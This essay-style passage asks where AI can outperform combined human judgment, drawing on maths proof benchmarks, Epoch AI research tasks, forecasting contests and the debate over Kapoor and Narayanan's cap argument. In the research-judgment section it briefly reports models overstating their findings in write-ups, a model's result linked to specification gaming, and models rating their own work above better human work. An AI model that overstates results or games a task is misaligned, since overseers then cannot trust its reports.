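The results come from First Proof (2026), which also reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The first two entries in the table each solved two fewer problems in the previous batch, four months earlier. With only ten problems, a score of 9 is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

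A perfect score would not show that there is room above the profession, because mathematicians had already solved all ten problems. The test measures how much of the ordinary work of proving things the systems can do. It also has no human baseline for the same task. Most mathematicians would probably solve few of the problems in a day, since they come from fields as far apart as topology and statistics.

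*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in the previous batch the models found obscure references and applied familiar techniques with great patience. In one case a model used a strategy that the people who set the problem had considered but found too tedious. The systems are weaker where graders look beyond correctness. In the third batch, the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative marks for exposition.

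### Research judgment

Much of research is deciding what to try and which results matter, and no program can check those decisions. The evidence on this part of research is much less favourable to AI. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) discusses CRUX, a Princeton project in which AI agents worked on research questions whose answers human researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected the resulting papers.

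In October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a method of training AI that would match a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

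One disadvantage for the models is that each had a limited budget, while the human method was the published winner among many researchers' attempts, most of which presumably failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. But the field's best method is the right baseline for judging whether AI can advance the field.

The task had a measurable score, so a lack of checking can't be the whole explanation. The time each check takes may matter, because testing a training method means running an experiment. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, one run takes only seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable added new ideas to the best existing solution, while two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, mostly shortened the training schedule.

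In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on work its own staff do. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

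Epoch's staff set both the tasks and the standard, which favours people who already know what their colleagues value, much as a panel of doctors does well when its own verdicts are the answer key. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which this advantage can't easily explain. A model with that bias can't use the method that works so well in mathematics, because it could write 1,000 drafts of a report but would be a poor judge of which one to keep.

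## Predicting where AI will outperform combined human judgment

AI now outperforms whole professions at predicting protein structures and proving some theorems, but it has only matched the best human teams at forecasting world events. One explanation is that a good combination of human forecasts is already so close to the best possible accuracy that AI has almost no room to improve on it. If that is right, the same reasoning should show which other tasks have a similar limit.

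### The argument for a cap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good combination of people's judgments uses nearly all the available information.
2. The error that remains is irreducible.
3. AI has the same information as the people.
4. Therefore AI can at most match the combination.

Its best-known source is Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They write that in many areas irreducible error is high and people are "essentially near that limit". They don't state the first and third premises, but the conclusion needs both. If people had overlooked some of the available facts, they wouldn't be near the limit, and if AI had facts that people lacked, its limit would be higher than theirs.

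Kapoor and Narayanan accept that machines far surpass people at chess. They attribute this to speed, because chess rewards long chains of fast calculation and most real tasks don't. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* list three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. On this view, AI can far surpass people only where the limit is computational.

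It can be hard to tell whether a task is limited by knowledge or by computation until somebody gets past the limit. Much of the limit on protein structure prediction was computational, since AlphaFold made its large improvement by learning from structures that biologists had already published. But during the field's ten-year plateau, the task could easily have seemed limited by knowledge.

### What they predicted, and the record so far

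Kapoor and Narayanan made their view testable by predicting that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their forecasting claim is strongest for teams of people, especially teams with "simple automated tools".

The passage doesn't set a deadline, say how large a lead would be meaningful, or specify which tools a team may use. If a team may consult an AI forecaster, it can copy the AI's answer and never fall far behind, which would make the prediction almost impossible to refute. A fair test would allow search engines, spreadsheets and a formula that corrects the team's usual errors, but no language models. The formula would also address Kapoor and Narayanan's own doubt about how much allowance to make for people's poor calibration.

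Some researchers had claimed superhuman forecasting even before the essay came out. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* describes a test of a bot called FiveThirtyNine on 177 past Metaculus questions. The bot could read only news from before a cut-off date, but a commenter on *ai forecasting bots incoming* pointed out that this doesn't stop every leak. An earlier article that correctly predicted an event attracts more readers afterward, so it ranks higher in search results. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* called several such claims from 2024 misleading, while acknowledging that FutureSearch sells a rival product.

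The essay's prediction still looked likely to hold in July 2025. Lu (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that the best models had better Brier scores than the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but did significantly worse than a group of experts. A year later, bots and Pros tied in their contests.

Some critics expected AI to go further. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained forecasters working without AI. AI could meet this standard by beating superforecasters or by getting a better Brier score than Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions.

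That deadline has just passed, and the result is borderline. The best bot beat six of the ten Pros in the Metaculus summer contest, which arguably meets the wording about "most" trained forecasters. But the best AI systems have only tied with teams of Pros and with superforecasters, and none on ForecastBench beat the market price once Dominus corrected for the number of entries. A strict judge would probably rule that the event hasn't happened.

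Ren and Khoja's near miss doesn't confirm the prediction in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, because AI may need more time. Ren and Khoja read the essay as ruling out an AI lead for at least a decade, and less than two years have passed. Alexander disagrees with most of the essay, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. The record to December 2026 contains none either.

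### Do people already use nearly all the information?

The first premise is false for a plain average. Ten people with separate clues can each say 60%, which makes the average 60%, when their pooled evidence justifies 98%. Defenders of the prediction can reply that it concerns trained teams with simple tools, which do much better. In the Good Judgment Project, a plain average of superforecasters' forecasts did as well as methods that had learned from past results, so there was little left for a formula to recover.

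In other fields, adding human judgment may make AI's predictions worse. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest in which AI identified the more successful venture in nearly four out of five cases. Mixing in people's judgments made the predictions less accurate. Csaszar, one of the researchers, said the usual wisdom-of-crowds logic did not hold there.

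When adding people's judgments makes an AI's forecasts worse, the people may still know something useful, because the result depends on how much weight each gets. Suppose the AI's average squared error is 1, the people's is 4, and their errors are independent. An equal average of the two has an error of 1.25, which is worse than the AI alone. If the AI gets four times as much weight as the people, the error falls to 0.8.

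Success with ventures may also not carry over to politics. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, call geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain", because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. That is a good reason to doubt statistical models that need numerical data, but a weaker reason to doubt language models, which can read the same news reports and speeches as a human analyst.

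### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Kapoor and Narayanan cite one study, the Fragile Families Challenge, for the claim that people are near the limit. But nobody compared the entrants' models with a panel of human forecasters. The study therefore shows high error in one field, not that people are close to the limit in another.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human expertise and argues that, despite real limits to prediction, AI could still improve substantially on people through better mental simulation and pattern recognition. The argument is based on how experts think, and the paper does not estimate how much room remains.

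Even a correctly measured limit applies only to the data behind it. Suppose that on the eve of an election the polls put a candidate two points ahead, and the error in her lead has a standard deviation of four points. Her chance of winning is about 69%, and the best expected Brier score is 0.213. If better polling halves that standard deviation, the new polls will usually make the result look much more certain one way or the other, and the best expected score improves to about 0.10. The gain of 0.11 comes from better data, with no improvement in reasoning, and is eleven times the room for improvement in the first section's worked case.

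Defenders reply, with good reason, that better polls would help human forecasters too. New data make better predictions possible for everyone, and they give AI an advantage only if people can't make full use of them. This could happen when a source is too large for a team to read, or when nobody understands what a measurement means, as with the signs of a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina.

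Ren and Khoja expect AI to far exceed some accepted limits. They give a 70% chance that AI will be able to build 30-day deterministic weather models by 2050, although the limit estimated from the physics-based models described earlier is about 13 days.

### Does AI have the same information?

AI and people can usually find the same public facts, but AI can read more sources. This helps only if the extra sources contain something new. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the system took five minutes to answer and cited 212 sources.

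Given unlimited time, a team with a search engine and translation software could find anything important in those sources, so the cap could still hold for such a team. Real teams, however, stop reading long before they run out of material. The size of AI's advantage therefore depends on how much of the relevant material people have already read. Thousands of people have read everything that matters about a US presidential race, while perhaps nobody has done so for a local election in Ethiopia.

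*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) also challenges the premise, arguing that a model that accurately predicts people's judgments must contain the unspoken knowledge behind them, and that engineers may be able to use that knowledge in ways that people can't.

For example, suppose a bank officer's usual estimate of a borrower's risk is off by 6 percentage points, and her answers vary around that estimate from day to day with a standard deviation of 8 points. Her average squared error is 36 + 64, or 100. A model that learns her usual estimate has a squared error of 36, so it is more accurate than the officer it imitates. But a panel of officers would also average away the daily variation, so this effect alone only makes AI as accurate as a panel. To do better, a model would have to connect information that no panel brings together.

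The post concedes that the evidence for superhuman imitators is unclear, partly because many benchmarks use human answers as the answer key.

### Hard to profit from is not the same as right

A combined judgment can be wrong even if nobody makes money by disagreeing with it, though people sometimes defend one on those grounds. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this distinction in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when a person should expect to do something unusually well. *Inadequate Equilibria: Summary and Review* defines a price as inefficient if someone can correctly predict its average future movement, and inexploitable if nobody can profit from such predictions. It defines a system as inadequate if one person can't fix it because several people would have to change what they do at the same time.

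Suppose the last bus leaves a railway station two minutes before the evening train arrives. Every passenger can see that it should leave later, but none can make money from knowing this, and changing the timetable takes an agreement between the bus company, the drivers and the council. The timetable is inexploitable even though it is plainly wrong. Share prices, by contrast, are hard to profit from because they are nearly right. According to *Book Review*, Yudkowsky considers the short-term relative prices of heavily traded assets the most efficient prices in the world.

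Prices in small prediction markets can stay wrong when the research needed to correct them costs more than a trader could earn from it. Suppose a contract costs 70 cents, the true chance is 80%, and only 100 contracts are for sale. A buyer who knows the true chance can expect to make $10. If finding it out takes $30 worth of someone's time, nobody will bother, and the price will stay ten points too low. An AI that can do the research for $8 would make $2, so correcting the price would be worthwhile. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the size of the errors that remain depends on the cost of research.

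Yudkowsky gives three main causes of inadequacy outside markets. The people who decide may not be the ones who benefit, one side may know things that the other can't verify, or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by changing alone. Each can leave a poor human baseline in place for years. A hospital might keep using a weak risk score because the managers who choose it never see the patients it misclassifies.

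AI that outperforms combined human judgment may still not replace it. In *living in an inadequate world*, Yudkowsky warns against the "Free Energy Fallacy", the belief that one can win just by doing better on the measure one cares about. Hospital managers, for example, may care more about price or who gets blamed for a mistake than about accuracy. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. That is plausible in a market, where one bold trader can move the price, but less so in medicine, where each hospital decides for itself.

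Outsiders can also be wrong about which systems are broken. Yudkowsky's leading example was the Bank of Japan, whose policy he thought had cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that this example is mistaken and that the mistake undermines a key point of the book. The distinction between inexploitable and correct doesn't depend on the example, but the dispute shows why a supposed improvement should be tested on new cases before anyone believes in it.

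### Five questions to ask about a task

These questions help to predict whether AI can go well beyond combined human judgment or will only match it.

- Do the available facts settle the outcome? A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and a patient either has a tumour today or doesn't. Next year's election depends partly on events that haven't happened. If a complete investigation today could give the answer, the ceiling is high, and any plateau in human performance may be temporary.
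- Can someone check answers cheaply and reliably? If so, an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the right one, as it can with proofs in Lean. A slightly imperfect checker is much less useful. Kapoor and Narayanan describe experiments on coding tasks in which, with such a checker, performance often peaked and then fell after about ten attempts.
- Does skill build up over many steps? Someone who wins 52% of points will win a match to 201 points about 79% of the time. The same two-point edge on a single event with a 50% price improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. Long tasks can therefore turn a slight advantage into a near-certain win, but they do the same for a slight weakness.
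- Do rivals compete the advantage away? When an AI beats a market price, its owner trades on the difference, which moves the price towards the AI's forecast. The next test then compares AI with a price that already includes AI's work, so a tie would not mean that AI had no skill. Tumours don't adjust in this way, and neither do theorems.
- Does the human baseline already use most of the data? One way to find out is to give a good panel more material and see whether it improves. If it does, the panel was not near its limit. If it doesn't, the extra data may be useless, or people may be unable to read what is in them.

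An insurance company might face two tasks that lead to opposite predictions about whether AI will outperform people. After a storm, it wants to know whether the damage to each roof is older than the storm. Earlier satellite photographs often show this, an inspector can check a sample, and claims handlers usually have time to look at only a few pictures. Although the task has only one step and dishonest customers may adapt a little, AI could probably do far better than a panel of claims handlers.

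The company also wants to forecast how many hurricanes will hit the coast next year. The weather that decides this hasn't happened yet, there is only one result a year, and forecasters already use most of the relevant measurements. AI might gain something by using those measurements better, but a large lead would be surprising, and it would take many years to detect.

The questions fit cases whose results are already known, but nobody has tested them by making predictions in advance and scoring them. One favourable answer is also not enough to predict that AI will do better. For example, a program can score any new method of training AI, but the models that Epoch AI asked to invent one fell far short of the human method.

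### What AI can add without being more accurate

Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI will never forecast better than a good team, it would still be much cheaper. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cost $8, while hiring human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance, a rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement doesn't prove any of them right, since they could share mistaken assumptions and nobody can check until 2040.

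AI's low cost matters most for the many decisions that never justified a panel. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions a year in which a good forecast would be worth $200 on average. A panel that costs $10,000 per question would lose money. An AI that costs $8 per question would produce a net gain of $192,000 a year, even if it were no more accurate than the panel.

Forecasters who update more often can also be more accurate than equally skilled ones who update less. On ForecastBench, ten days of news and trading improved the Brier score of market prices by 0.0076. If a panel meets once a month, its forecast is 15 days old on average. An equally skilled AI that updates its forecast every day could therefore have a noticeably better average score. So could human forecasters, if anyone could afford to pay them to keep working on every question.

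AI can also answer questions that no market covers. Markets offer only a limited set of questions of general interest, according to Alexander, and traders sometimes exploit the small print that decides how a question resolves. People can ask an AI the question they care about, although the AI's track record comes mostly from ordinary questions about elections, wars and the economy.

Performance may be much worse on unusual questions. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A 5% event should happen sometimes, so this case alone proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters could correct their estimates.

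Users may also ignore forecasts they don't like. Alexander asked about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. His own movement is working for such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable. He may be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject AI forecasts the first time they seriously challenge his views.

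### Conditional and causal questions

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one option instead of another. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another occurs, such as a recession if the opposition wins the next election. Markets rarely price these questions. The exchange has to refund every trader if the condition isn't met, and Alexander says conditional markets attract fewer customers than sports betting.

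There is therefore often no combined human judgment to beat, but AI has also done poorly here. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models didn't seem to fully understand the idea of a condition. Experts told him that AI would probably get better at this gradually, and that it was still behind the top superforecasters. The institute expects a new benchmark to provide better measurements within a few months.

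Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a voter or a minister. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 20% of the time if it is strong. A recession follows in 60% of weak economies and 10% of strong ones, whoever wins.

| Economy before the election | Chance of recession if the opposition wins | Chance of recession if it loses |
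|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 60% |
| Strong | 10% | 10% |
| Not specified | 50% | 20% |

The bottom row is what an ideal conditional market would show. In this example the opposition has no effect on the chance of a recession, but a reader could easily conclude from that row that it makes one much more likely, because the opposition wins more often when the economy is already weak. A causal forecast has to compare outcomes under the same economic conditions, as the first two rows do.

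Forecasters can do this by splitting the question into branches. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches, far too many for a human panel. At $8 each, an AI could forecast all of them for about $8,000. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that no studies show how well it works. The method depends on listing the right facts. If the list left out the state of the economy, the forecasts would repeat the mistake in the bottom row.

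Most causal forecasts about politics can't be scored, because they compare two options and only one of them ever happens. Forecasts of randomised experiments can be scored, because the experiments try both. GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments at least as accurately as human forecasters did, so these causal forecasts passed a real test. But each of those experiments measured people's immediate reactions to a short message, and predicting those is very different from predicting how an election will affect an economy a year later.
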